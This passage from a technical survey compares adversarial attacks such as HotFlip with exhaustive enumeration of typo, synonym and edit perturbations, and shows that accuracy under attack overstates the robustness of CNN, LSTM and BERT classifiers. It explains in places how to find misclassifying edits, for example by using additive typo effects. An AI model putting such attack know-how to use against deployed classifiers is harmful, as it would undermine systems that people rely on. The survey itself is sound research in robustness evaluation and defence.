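versions, where the terms count the original and the texts with one, two and three typos. For words, Huang and colleagues took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept those with the same part of speech. The largest sets in the test data have these sizes:

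| | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG-News, characters | 722 | 260,282 | not enumerated |

The SST character row fits the formula with n = 205, and the AG-News row with n = 721. Huang and colleagues allowed three changes on SST but stopped at two typos on AG-News, because a third typo in a news item of that length would bring the total to about 62 million versions.

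### What HotFlip found and what enumeration found

They compared four training methods. Normal training uses only the original texts. Data augmentation adds a randomly altered version of each text. Adversarial training instead adds the version that HotFlip picks to attack the current network, with the same weight as the original. The fourth method uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to penalise an upper limit on the loss over all permitted versions. The last two columns are calculated from the three published figures.

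| Test | Training | Standard | Under HotFlip | Exact | Gap (points) | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, up to 3 typos | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 26.2 | 62% |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 24.1 | 64% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 49.1 | 8% |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.0 | 100% |
| SST words, up to 3 synonyms | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 1.5 | 90% |
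| | Data augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 1.1 | 92% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 2.2 | 79% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 0.7 | 87% |
| AG-News characters, up to 2 typos | Normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 10.3 | 58% |
| | Data augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 5.5 | 66% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 3.9 | 56% |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.0 | 100% |

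The gap is largest for the SST character classifier with adversarial training. Its accuracy falls from 79.0% to 74.9% under HotFlip, but to 25.8% when every possible typo is checked. Of the 1,821 test sentences, about 969 are classified correctly when unaltered but have at least one misclassified version. HotFlip found such a version for only about 75 of them, so the other 894 or so were counted as robust.

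Comparing training methods only by standard accuracy and accuracy under HotFlip can also lead to choosing the less robust one. On SST characters, adversarial training beats IBP on both standard accuracy (79.0% against 74.2%) and accuracy under HotFlip (74.9% against 73.1%), but its exact robust accuracy, computed by enumeration, is 47 points lower. On SST words and AG-News, HotFlip and enumeration rank the four methods in the same order.

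HotFlip found every breakable text for the IBP-trained character classifiers, but few texts were breakable. The 100% on SST is calculated from about 20 sentences, 1.1% of the test set.

Some of the errors HotFlip missed are very simple. One classifier labels "you 've seen them a million times ." as negative, and HotFlip could not change that label. Enumeration showed that a single typo, "sern" for "seen", changes it to positive. The sentence has 26 letters, so it has 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, for the total of 2,951 mentioned earlier. Trying only the single typos would have exposed the error within 26 runs of the classifier.

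Huang and colleagues give three more errors of this kind. Changing "your" to "tour" or "provides" to "gives" turns a positive label negative, and changing "loudly" to "aloud" turns a negative label positive. All four errors need only one change, though examples chosen for publication may be simpler than the typical miss. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, a 2020 paper that also reports exact figures, gives the general reason for enumerating: sets of discrete edits can be easy to enumerate but hard for a gradient-based attack to explore.

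### Training and testing with the same attack

Adversarial training is meant to make the worst version of each text harmless. Its ideal objective is to minimise, averaged over the training texts,

max over z in B(x) of loss(z).

Nobody can compute this maximum quickly, so the training uses loss(A(x)) instead, where A(x) is the version HotFlip picks. A(x) is only one member of B(x), so a low value of loss(A(x)) doesn't guarantee a low maximum. IBP training replaces the maximum with an upper bound, so when the bound is low, the maximum must be low too.

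The network can reduce loss(A(x)) in two ways. It can learn to label all versions correctly, which is the purpose of the training. Or it can change so that HotFlip picks a harmless version. Suppose a sentence allows three single typos, A, B and C, and HotFlip submits the one with the lowest estimated margin. These invented figures show how its choice might change:

| Typo | Estimated margin before training | Actual margin before training | Estimated margin after training | Actual margin after training |
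|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Before training, HotFlip submits version A of the sentence, and the network mislabels it. Training corrects A but also changes the gradients HotFlip uses for its estimates. HotFlip now submits C, which the network labeled correctly all along. The sentence then counts as robust, although the network still mislabels B. Training never corrects B either, because HotFlip no longer submits any version with a high loss.

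The totals for SST characters suggest that something like this happened on a large scale. On the normally trained network, HotFlip broke 43.3% of the test sentences and missed errors in another 26.2%. On the adversarially trained one, it broke 4.1% and missed errors in 49.1%. If both networks mislabel roughly the same unaltered sentences, and adversarial training made no robust sentence breakable, then at most 26.2 of those 49.1 points come from sentences whose errors HotFlip had already missed. The other 23 or so come from sentences that HotFlip used to break. More than half of the sentences it had broken would therefore still be breakable after the training, but HotFlip could no longer break them.

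This goes beyond what Huang and colleagues tested. They report totals rather than results for each sentence, and they did not attack the trained networks with a second method or compare HotFlip's estimates with the actual effects of typos. Their figures do show that the training improved resistance to HotFlip far more than robustness. Compared with normal training, it raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38.4 points and exact robust accuracy by 15.5.

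Training against an attack does not always sharply reduce the share of errors it finds. On AG-News, HotFlip found 58% of the breakable texts on the normally trained network and 56% on the adversarially trained one. Exact robust accuracy rose by 16.5 points, but accuracy under HotFlip rose by only 10.1, so the attack understated the benefit of the training. On SST words, the share found fell moderately, from 90% to 79%. The AG-News experiment differs from the SST character experiment in text length, network depth and the number of typos at test time, and we cannot tell from the figures which of these prevented the collapse.

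Other experiments also suggest that a network learns to resist mainly the kind of attack used in its training. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three training methods on AG-News. HotFlip's beam search succeeded 69.32% of the time after their own adversarial training, 87.43% after training with noise added to the vectors that represent characters, and 95.63% after training on texts with random character changes. Their own method used the same gradient estimate as the test attack, but it also produced more damaging texts than random changes do, so the comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed.

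Adversarial training can make a classifier more vulnerable to attacks that make a different kind of change from the one it was trained to resist. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced Charmer, the character-level attack mentioned earlier, in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* and tested it on networks trained to resist an attack that replaces whole words or word pieces. Charmer's success rate was 3.32 points higher on these networks than on networks with standard training. This comparison involves two different perturbation sets, so the 3.32 points are not a gap in the sense used here.

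### Does the size of the perturbation set explain the gap?

Huang and colleagues point out that HotFlip overestimates robust accuracy by more when there are more versions of a sentence to search. With adversarial training, the overestimate is 49.1 points for SST characters, with up to 1.4 million versions per sentence, and 2.2 points for SST words, with at most 5,136. Normal training and data augmentation show the same pattern. IBP training reverses it, with no overestimate for characters and 0.7 points for words.

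The earlier formula for the gap separates two effects:

- SST characters, adversarial training: 53.2 points breakable × 92% missed = 49.1 points
- SST words, adversarial training: 10.4 points breakable × 21% missed = 2.2 points

The character classifier has about five times as many breakable sentences, and HotFlip's miss rate on them is just over four times as high. Together, these differences make the gap about 22 times as large.

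Adding versions of a text to B(x) can only lower exact robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the classifier must be right on the new versions as well as the old ones. This reasoning applies to a fixed text, not to comparisons between texts of different lengths. Longer texts have more versions, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues found by enumeration that the texts robust to any single edit were longer on average than the others, at 248 characters against 221 on AG-News and 110 against 93 on SST-2. They suggest that one changed character matters less in a long text.

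The size of the set explains the fraction missed less well. The four SST character classifiers are all tested on the same sets, yet the share HotFlip finds ranges from 8% to 100%. With normal training, HotFlip finds a slightly smaller share on AG-News (58%) than on SST characters (62%), although the largest AG-News set is less than a fifth as large.

The same one-edit experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that an attack can be almost exact even on large sets. Their networks closely follow the design of Huang and colleagues, and their sets hold up to 85,686 versions on AG-News, compared with 5,136 for SST words. Across four datasets and three variants of the training method, the gap between Charmer and enumeration never exceeded 0.17 points. With one edit, Charmer comes close to trying every change that matters, because it places a test character at every position, measures the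 loss each time, and then tries every character at the most sensitive positions.

Those networks may also have been easier to attack accurately. Their training limited how far any single edit could move the margin and did not use Charmer's texts. The results being compared therefore differ in the attack, the training and the number of edits.

The design of the SST character network gives a further reason to suspect HotFlip's estimates rather than the number of versions. Each filter covers five characters at a time, so two typos at least five characters apart never affect the same filter position. Because the network averages over positions and then applies a linear layer, their effects on the margin add up exactly. An attacker could run the classifier once for each single typo, at most 205 times, and then work out the worst combination of well-separated typos without running it again.

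So a search that measures actual scores can easily find errors that need only one typo, or several typos far apart, even among 1.4 million versions. HotFlip relies instead on gradient estimates, which can be badly wrong. Huang and colleagues did not try a search based on measured scores, so we do not know how many of the 894 missed sentences it would have broken.

When changes do interact, a heuristic search can fail even if the set of possible changes is very small. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) examines software that writes a program from a few examples of inputs and outputs, and searches for edits to the examples that make it write a different program. With one edit allowed, there were only 15 to 18 candidates to check, and greedy search, beam search and exact search all succeeded where one edit was enough. On tasks that needed two edits, exact search and a beam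 of width 32 succeeded, but greedy search failed because the first edit looked harmless until the second was in place. This software is not a text classifier, but the result shows that a small set of changes doesn't guarantee a small gap between heuristic and exact search.

### More changes and larger networks

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of permitted changes from one to six. On the word classifiers, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off as the number rose, but enumeration kept finding new errors up to five substitutions, the most it could feasibly check. When accuracy under an attack levels off, the search may therefore have stopped making use of the extra changes, even though further substitutions could still cause errors.

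The exact figures depend on narrow rules. Each letter can change to only one neighbouring key, and insertions, deletions and swaps are not allowed. If an attacker could also use those, the exact robust accuracy of the adversarially trained SST classifier would be at most 25.8%. Its accuracy under HotFlip might not fall too, since HotFlip would first have to find the new errors.

Huang and colleagues tested only HotFlip, on networks with one convolutional layer, so their results don't give a figure for other attacks or larger models. They list the small number of layers and the limited range of network types as limitations of their work. A search that measures scores might have found many more of the errors in the same classifiers. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, let distant words influence each other, so the effects of separate typos no longer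 simply add up. The 49-point gap shows that an attack can miss nearly all the breakable texts of one classifier, but it doesn't estimate how many an attack would miss on a transformer.

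## Combined edits: when the attack ranks training methods in the wrong order

Huang and colleagues allowed one kind of edit at a time, either keyboard typos or synonyms. People typing in a hurry also drop, add and swap letters. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations*, let an attacker combine different kinds of edit in one text. They trained small networks in five ways and again checked every permitted version of each text. They wanted to show that their own training method produces more robust networks, but their tables also reveal how often accuracy under HotFlip ranks two training methods in the wrong order.

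### Specifying the edits

Each edit T has a match function, which picks out the pieces of text it applies to, and a replace function, which lists what may go in their place. "Delete a stop word", for example, matches words such as "the" and "of" and replaces them with nothing. A specification lists the edits, each with a limit:

S = { (T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ) }

The attacker may apply edit Tᵢ up to δᵢ times, and no two edits may touch the same piece of text. B(x) contains x and every text that S allows. Suppose the attacker may delete at most one stop word from "the plot of the film" and may keep "film" or replace it with "movie" or "picture". There are four choices for the deletion (including none) and three for the last word, so B(x) has 12 members.

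For networks that read characters, Zhang and colleagues swapped neighbouring characters, deleted characters, inserted a keyboard neighbour to the right of a character, and replaced characters with keyboard neighbours. For networks that read words, they deleted stop words, duplicated words and replaced words with synonyms. In one news item, two swaps and two replacements turned "ky. company wins grant to study peptides" into "yk. compnay wins granf to st8dy peptides" and changed the label from Sci/Tech to World.

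Combining edits quickly increases the computation needed for enumeration. In a 240-character news item, two deletions and two replacements can be placed in about 809 million ways, before counting the choices of replacement letters. Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed two edits of each kind on AG-News only within the first 30 or 35 characters. A limit of 30 characters reduces the number of placements to 164,430. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, they allowed character edits anywhere but only one of each kind.

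### Training that searches some edits and bounds others

Three of the five training methods are familiar: normal training, random augmentation and adversarial training with HotFlip. The other two are variants of A3T, short for Augmented Abstract Adversarial Training, which Zhang and colleagues introduced. A3T splits the permitted edits into two groups and treats each training text as follows:

1. It searches the first group of edits for a few altered texts with a high loss.
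2. Around each of these texts, it builds a region that contains everything the second group of edits could turn it into.
3. It uses IBP to get an upper limit on the loss in each region. The network then trains to reduce the highest of these limits.

To build the region, write the text as a list of numbers x, and let x₁, …, x_m be all the texts with exactly one edit from the second group. If up to δ such edits are allowed, A3T moves each of these texts δ times as far from x:

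vᵢ = x + δ(xᵢ − x)

The region is the convex hull of x and the points vᵢ, which means all their weighted averages. It contains every text with k ≤ δ edits in separate places, because such a text is itself a weighted average:

x + Σ(xᵢ − x) = (1 − k/δ)x + (1/δ)Σvᵢ

where both sums run over the k edits. Take the string "ab", where "a" may become "z" and "b" may become "g", with both edits allowed. The single edits give "zb" and "ag". Doubling the distance of each from "ab" gives two points whose midpoint is "zg", the string with both edits. The region also contains points that correspond to no text, and A3T enlarges it further by enclosing it in a box, so the limit on the loss may be too high.

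This construction works only if every version has the same length. An insertion or deletion shifts all the later characters, so A3T searches for those edits and bounds the replacements. Swaps preserve length, but Zhang and colleagues chose to search for them too. When they bounded both swaps and replacements on SST-2, standard accuracy fell to 58.8%, from 77.0% with normal training. On AG-News, bounding both worked about as well as A3T.

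The two variants of A3T differ only in step 1. A3T(HotFlip) uses HotFlip for the search, while A3T(search) searches the permitted edits explicitly. Neither variant proves robustness, because the search may miss the worst text and the bound covers only edits to the texts the search found.

### The wrong winner on film reviews

The character-level SST-2 classifier is the same kind of small network in which Huang and colleagues found their 49-point gap. For each pair of columns in this table, the attacker may make one edit of each kind named.

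| Training | Swap + replace: under HotFlip | Exact | Delete + replace: under HotFlip | Exact | Insert + replace: under HotFlip | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.5% | 23.0% | 50.7% | 25.8% | 51.0% | 24.4% |
| Random augmentation | 47.1% | 28.2% | 56.4% | 29.3% | 57.0% | 33.8% |
| HotFlip | 63.9% | 34.8% | 67.1% | 38.0% | 70.4% | 33.4% |
| A3T(HotFlip) | 54.8% | 35.2% | 58.2% | 32.9% | 66.3% | 44.7% |
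| A3T(search) | 57.1% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 44.8% | 65.0% | 55.2% |

With insertions and replacements, the HotFlip-trained network scores 70.4% under HotFlip attack and the A3T(search) network 65.0%, but their exact accuracies are 33.4% and 55.2%. Choosing between them by accuracy under HotFlip would mean picking the network that is less robust by 21.8 points, or about 400 of the 1,821 test sentences. Accuracy under HotFlip also ranks them in the wrong order with swaps and with deletions. Standard accuracy would lead to the same choice, since the HotFlip-trained network scores higher on it in all three cases (76.1% against 71.6% with insertions).

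HotFlip training also looks much better than random augmentation when the attacker may insert and replace letters. Its accuracy under HotFlip is 13.4 points higher (70.4% against 57.0%), but its exact robust accuracy is 0.4 points lower (33.4% against 33.8%). That difference is only about seven sentences and could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the large improvement seen under attack. With the other two combinations, HotFlip training did improve exact robust accuracy over random augmentation, by 6.6 points for swaps and 8.7 for deletions, though its advantage under HotFlip was larger, at 16.8 and 10.7 points.

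The two variants of A3T give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the search used in training. With insertions, replacing HotFlip with an explicit search lowered accuracy under HotFlip by 1.3 points but raised exact robust accuracy by 10.5 points. Training on the texts HotFlip generates therefore seems to improve accuracy under HotFlip in a way that doesn't carry over to the rest of B(x), as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

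The share of breakable texts that HotFlip finds is consistent with this explanation. On the normally trained network, it finds 75% with swaps, 51% with deletions and 49% with insertions. After HotFlip training, those shares drop to 20%, 25% and 13%.

The 48.7% that *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* prints for A3T(search) with swaps is doubtful. The paper gives the gain over normal training as 15.7 points, which would make the figure 38.7%, and its averages also match the lower value. HotFlip training reached only 34.8%, so ranking the methods by accuracy under HotFlip puts the wrong one first whichever value is correct. The tables give one figure per method, with no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences deserve little weight.

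### Where the ranking held

On AG-News, by contrast, HotFlip training leaves gaps of only 0.8 points with swaps, 2.2 with deletions and 3.3 with insertions, and accuracy under HotFlip ranks all five training methods correctly every time.

HotFlip is not much better at finding errors here, though. With insertions and replacements, the HotFlip-trained AG-News network has a standard accuracy of 86.8%, an accuracy under attack of 85.9% and an exact robust accuracy of 82.6%. The attack missed 79% of the breakable texts, versus 87% on SST-2. The gap between accuracy under attack and exact robust accuracy is small because only 4.2% of the AG-News texts are breakable, compared with 42.7% of those in SST-2.

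When more news items were breakable, the gap between accuracy under HotFlip and exact robust accuracy was large, ranging from 11.4 to 20.1 points with normal training. The attack figures therefore understate the benefit of HotFlip training on AG-News. With insertions, HotFlip training raised accuracy under HotFlip by 6.8 points and exact robust accuracy by 23.6. On SST-2, the corresponding gains were 19.4 and 9.0, so the attack overstated the benefit.

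Several differences between the two experiments could explain why so few news items were breakable. The attacker could alter only the opening of each item, which left most of the text intact. A news item usually contains many words that point to its topic, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word. The AG-News network also had more layers. Zhang and colleagues did not vary these differences one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The exact figures apply only to edits in the opening characters, and could be lower if the attacker could edit the whole item.

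The word-level SST-2 networks fall between these cases. A3T(search) came first or joint first under the HotFlip attack in all three combinations of edits, and it was also the most robust. But when the attacker could delete stop words, duplicate words and replace words with synonyms, up to twice each, HotFlip training scored slightly higher than A3T(HotFlip) under attack (69.0% against 68.1%), although its exact accuracy was lower (51.0% against 55.1%).

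Five training methods make ten pairs for each combination of edits, or 90 pairs over the nine combinations. Ranking the methods by accuracy under HotFlip put 79 pairs in the right order, tied one and got ten wrong, seven of them on the character-level SST-2 network. In nine of the ten, the method ranked too high had relied more on HotFlip during training. The ranking was therefore reliable for most pairs, but much less so for comparing a method trained against HotFlip with one that used it less or not at all. Researchers make this comparison when they test a new defence against adversarial training.

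### The same test on LSTMs

A year later, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) repeated the comparison on LSTMs and introduced ARC, a training method that bounds deletions and duplications as well as substitutions.

An LSTM keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates after each word. Two versions of a text have the same state until they first differ, so ARC computes that state only once. When different edits lead to different states at the same point, ARC encloses them in one interval for each number. For example, the intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12] become [1, 12]. This adds values that no version produces, but it keeps the computation proportional to the length of the text. If the final interval allows only the correct label, the text is provably robust.

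The attack and enumeration results differed most for a Bi-LSTM, which processes the text in both directions. The attacker could delete up to two stop words and duplicate up to two words in an SST-2 sentence.

| Training | Standard | Under HotFlip | Exact | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.0% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 6.4% |
| Random augmentation | 84.6% | 75.0% | 68.6% | 4.6% |
| HotFlip | 83.5% | 79.1% | 55.7% | 0.0% |
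| ARC | 82.6% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 66.2% |

HotFlip training ranks first by accuracy under attack but last by exact robust accuracy, which is measured by enumeration. Compared with normal training, it raised accuracy under HotFlip by 6.6 points but lowered exact robust accuracy by 9.8 points. On this evidence, adversarial training can make a network less robust to the edits it trains on even as its accuracy under attack improves. But with the same edits, HotFlip training raised the exact robust accuracy of an ordinary LSTM from 65.2% to 68.7%.

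Zhang and colleagues tested three types of network with three combinations of edits each. ARC had higher exact robust accuracy than HotFlip training in all nine cases. Under the HotFlip attack, however, HotFlip training had higher accuracy than ARC in seven cases, the same accuracy in one and lower accuracy in one.

The attack in these tests was probably somewhat stronger than the one from 2020. A text counted as robust only if the classifier correctly labeled both the original and HotFlip's five highest-ranked versions of it. Two A3T(HotFlip) networks have the same standard and exact accuracy in both papers, so they are presumably the same networks. Their accuracy under HotFlip is 1.6 and 1.4 points lower in the later paper, but still 1.7 and 10.6 points above their exact accuracy. Trying a few more of HotFlip's suggestions therefore corrected only a small part of the larger overestimate.

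More permitted edits widened the gap. For one LSTM trained with ARC, the attacker could duplicate words and substitute synonyms, each up to δ times:

| δ | Under HotFlip | Exact | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 61.9% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 67.9% | not enumerated | 45.0% |
| 5 | 67.6% | not enumerated | 41.7% |

The gap grows from 3.9 points to 7.0 as δ rises from 1 to 3. Above δ = 3, some sentences have too many versions to enumerate (about 10¹⁰ at δ = 5), so we know only that exact robust accuracy lies between the other two figures, which are almost 26 points apart at δ = 5.

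Accuracy under HotFlip overstated robustness much less on a set of edits designed for film reviews, such as repeating an exclamation mark. The gap on LSTMs was between 0.8 and 1.4 points for all four training methods, and HotFlip ranked them correctly. As on AG-News, few correctly labelled sentences were breakable.

Certified accuracy can also rank methods wrongly. On IMDB reviews with up to two synonym substitutions, ARC could certify 64.8% of the texts for a Bi-LSTM trained by the method of Jia and colleagues, but none for a network trained with ASCC, which uses gradients to look for high-loss points in a region around the permitted substitutions. Enumeration showed that the ASCC network was the more robust of the two, at 80.8% compared with 68.3%.

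### What is missing for current models

All these exact figures, and the newer ones that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2025, are for convolutional networks and LSTMs. Jones and colleagues obtained exact figures for BERT only by first mapping many spellings of a word to the same code.

There seems to be no published figure from 2025 or 2026 that compares an attack with enumeration for a large language model used as a classifier, although a limited search could have missed one. There also seems to be none for complete verification, which always ends with either a proof of robustness or a misclassified text. Verification methods for transformers exist, but the one that Zhang and colleagues cite covers small shifts in the vectors that represent words, rather than typos or deletions.

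Enumeration is practical for small sets of edits. If each of 1,000 test texts had 10,000 permitted versions, a full check would take at most 10 million runs of the classifier, or less than three hours at a thousand texts per second.

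## Robust encodings: an exact figure for BERT under typos in every word

When an attacker may misspell every word, a sentence from SST-2 has about 10^97 versions on average, far too many to enumerate. In 2020, Jones and colleagues changed the classifier by adding RobEn (short for "robust encodings"), which translates each text into a simpler code before BERT processes it. Many misspellings of a word translate into the same code, so all the versions of a typical SST-2 sentence produce fewer than nine different encoded sentences. BERT can classify every one of them, which gives the classifier's exact robust accuracy.

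### Grouping words that share typos

The attacker follows the typo rule described at the start: at most one edit in each word, with the first and last letters left in place. To resist such typos, RobEn sorts 100,000 frequent English words into clusters, and the most frequent word in each cluster serves as the code for all its members. It then encodes a text one word at a time:

1. A word in the vocabulary becomes the code of its cluster.
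2. A string outside the vocabulary may be a permitted typo of one or more vocabulary words. RobEn gives it the code of the most frequent of those words.
3. Any other string becomes the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word.

Jones and colleagues fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way on encoded training texts, and at test time BERT again sees only the codes.

Choosing the clusters is difficult. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the five-word vocabulary "at", "aunt", "about", "abet" and "abrupt". The typo "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", "aet" from "at" or "abet", "abut" from "abet" or "about", and "abrut" from "about" or "abrupt". Each typo gets only one code, so if "at" and "abet" are in different clusters, "aet" has the wrong code for one of them.

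One solution is to put two words in the same cluster whenever a chain of shared typos connects them. Jones and colleagues call this method connected component encodings. It encodes all five words as "at". No typo can change the code of a vocabulary word, but BERT can no longer tell "about" from "at".

Their second method, agglomerative clustering, accepts some instability to keep common words apart. It starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger most increases

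Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

until no merger helps. The two parts of the score are

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B_π(w)| and Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_w‖²

ρ(w) is the frequency of the word w, and |B_π(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. The vector v_w has a 1 in the position for w and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the cluster of w. Stab therefore penalises words whose code a typo can change, and Fid penalises clusters that group frequent words together.

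Merging two single words with frequencies p and q lowers Fid by 2pq/(p + q). If q is much smaller than p, this is close to 2q, so merging a rare word with a common one lowers Fid only slightly. Merging two words of equal frequency p lowers it by p. In the example, a sensible compromise puts "aunt" with "at", and "abet" and "abrupt" with "about". Only "abet" can then receive two codes, because four of its typos ("aet", "abt", "auet" and "abnt") are encoded as "at". Preventing this would require merging "at" and "about", which are both very common, to protect one rare word.

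Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, the value that gave the highest robust accuracy on the SST-2 development data. Raising γ increased standard accuracy but also the number of breakable sentences, so exact robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

### Checking codes instead of sentences

The attacker chooses a typo for each word independently, and RobEn encodes each word separately, so the number of possible encodings of a text is the product of the numbers for its words. For "the movie was miserable", finding every word's possible codes takes 728 look-ups, one for each permitted form of each word, whereas testing every permitted version of the sentence would take 431,842,320 runs of the classifier. If "movie" had three possible codes, "miserable" two and the other words one each, BERT would have to classify only six encoded sentences.

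Let α(z) be the code of a text z and g the BERT classifier, so that f(z) = g(α(z)). The reachable codes are the codes of the texts in B(x), so f is right on every text in B(x) exactly when g is right on every reachable code. The minimum over the codes therefore equals the minimum over B(x), which makes the check exact. The argument requires only that g be deterministic, so it applies to classifiers of any size.

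About 0.009% of test examples can still reach more than 10,000 codes, so Jones and colleagues count these examples as broken without checking them. Across all test examples, this can lower robust accuracy by at most 0.009 percentage points. The paper does not say which tasks the examples come from, so the effect on a small test set could be larger.

### A weak attack on six tasks

The tests use SST-2 and five other tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language problems. In MRPC and QQP, the model decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

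For comparison, Jones and colleagues attacked the same classifiers with a beam search of width 5, altering one word at a time. The search considers very few typos. For words with fewer than five letters it draws four at random, and for longer words it tries only deletions of an inner letter, so it tries at most seven of the 389 typos of "miserable". All combinations of its candidates for "the movie was miserable" would make no more than 1,000 sentences.

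These results are for agglomerative clusters. The gap and the share found are calculated from the published accuracies, and the last column gives the share of test texts whose permitted versions all have the same code.

| Task | Standard | Under beam search | Exact | Gap (points) | Share found | Single code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.1% | 82.1% | 80.7% | 1.4 | 42% | 66% |
| QQP | 85.0% | 83.2% | 81.4% | 1.8 | 50% | 63% |
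| MRPC | 83.8% | 82.8% | 80.9% | 1.9 | 34% | 50% |
| QNLI | 76.6% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 2.6 | 45% | 37% |
| MNLI | 69.1% | 65.3% | 62.8% | 2.5 | 60% | 35% |
| RTE | 59.2% | 52.7% | 49.8% | 2.9 | 69% | 25% |
| **Average** | **76.1%** | **73.4%** | **71.3%** | **2.1** | **56%** | **46%** |

On average, the attack missed 44% of the breakable texts but overstated robust accuracy by only 2.1 points. Because 4.8% of the texts were breakable, even an attack that missed all of them would have overstated it by just 4.8 points.

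The short candidate lists probably explain many of the misses. In the five-word example, four of the 129 typos of "abet" change its code, so an attack that draws four typos at random has about a 12% chance of including one of them. The missed errors also did not require changes to many words. When Jones and colleagues limited the attacker to changing four words, accuracy on every task still fell to the exact figure in the table.

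Even these small gaps affect comparisons between encodings. Connected component encodings average 72.7% standard accuracy, 70.6% accuracy under attack and 70.0% exact robust accuracy. Agglomerative clusters lead by 2.8 points under attack but by 1.3 points in exact robust accuracy. On QQP, accuracy under attack ranks the two in the wrong order. Agglomerative clusters score higher under attack (83.2% to 82.7%) but lower in exact robust accuracy (81.4% to 82.2%), which is computed by running BERT on every reachable code.

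### Why a single code leaves no gap

If every version of a text has the same code, BERT receives the same input whatever the attacker does. It therefore gives every version the same label, so the text counts equally towards standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and exact robust accuracy. Only texts with two or more codes can create a gap between these accuracies, and the gap can't exceed those texts' share of the test set.

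In the table, the gap grows from 1.4 points on SST-2 to 2.9 on RTE as single-code texts become rarer, except that MNLI and QNLI are out of order by 0.1 points. The gaps are far below their limits because a text with several codes is breakable only if BERT mislabels at least one of them. About 34% of SST-2 sentences have more than one code, but only 2.4% are both breakable and classified correctly when unaltered. On RTE, the figures are 75% and 9.4%. The attack found a larger share of the breakable texts on RTE than on SST-2, so RTE's gap is larger because more of its texts are breakable.

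Another experiment removes the gap. The attacker may put the inner letters of every word in any order but may not add, remove or replace letters. Jones and colleagues rebuilt the connected component clusters for this rule, so that each cluster corresponds to a first letter, a last letter and an unordered collection of inner letters. "From" and "form" therefore share a code. Rearranging the inner letters changes none of these, even for a string outside the vocabulary, so every text has exactly one code.

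Standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and exact robust accuracy are therefore equal on all six tasks, averaging 81.4%. Ordinary BERT's average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under a beam-search attack using the same kind of changes. The protection lowered standard accuracy by 4.8 points on average, with a 9.7-point drop on RTE and none on MRPC.

Under the original typo rule, connected components can't guarantee a single code for every text. They protect vocabulary words, but different edits may turn an unusual name outside the vocabulary into typos of different words. On SST-2, 87% of texts have a single code, compared with 40% on RTE.

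### Correcting typos instead of encoding them

An alternative to replacing words with codes is to restore the original spelling. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a neural typo corrector in front of BERT. For each word, the corrector receives the first letter, the last letter and the count of each letter in between, but not their order. A network reads these inputs across the sentence in both directions and predicts the intended words from a vocabulary of 10,000. If the corrector does not recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, use a second corrector with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

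On film-review sentences, one well-chosen edit reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. With the corrector and the neutral word, accuracy was 75.0% after one edit and 68.0% after two. The one-edit figures are exact, because the attack tried every permitted edit until one changed the label. For two edits, the attack kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second, so the two-edit figure is an upper bound on accuracy, as Pruthi and colleagues point out.

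They also found that correcting more words did not always make the classifier more robust. The corrector that fell back on a larger vocabulary got 6.9% of the words wrong, against 10.6% for the one that substituted "a". But BERT was less accurate under a one-edit attack with the first corrector (73.0%) than with the second (75.0%).

Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to what they call sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the corrector by trying every permitted misspelling of one word. Relative to the number of misspellings, it was 14.7% with the larger vocabulary and 11.3% with the neutral word. RobEn's stability score serves the same purpose, but each word has few enough codes to check them all.

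Jones and colleagues trained the version of the corrector with the neutral word for each of the six GLUE tasks and attacked it with the same weak beam search, now allowing a typo in every word. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 35.3%. Accuracy on MRPC fell to 30.1%, but in the original experiment, which used a sample of 200 examples, it was still 82.5% after two edits.
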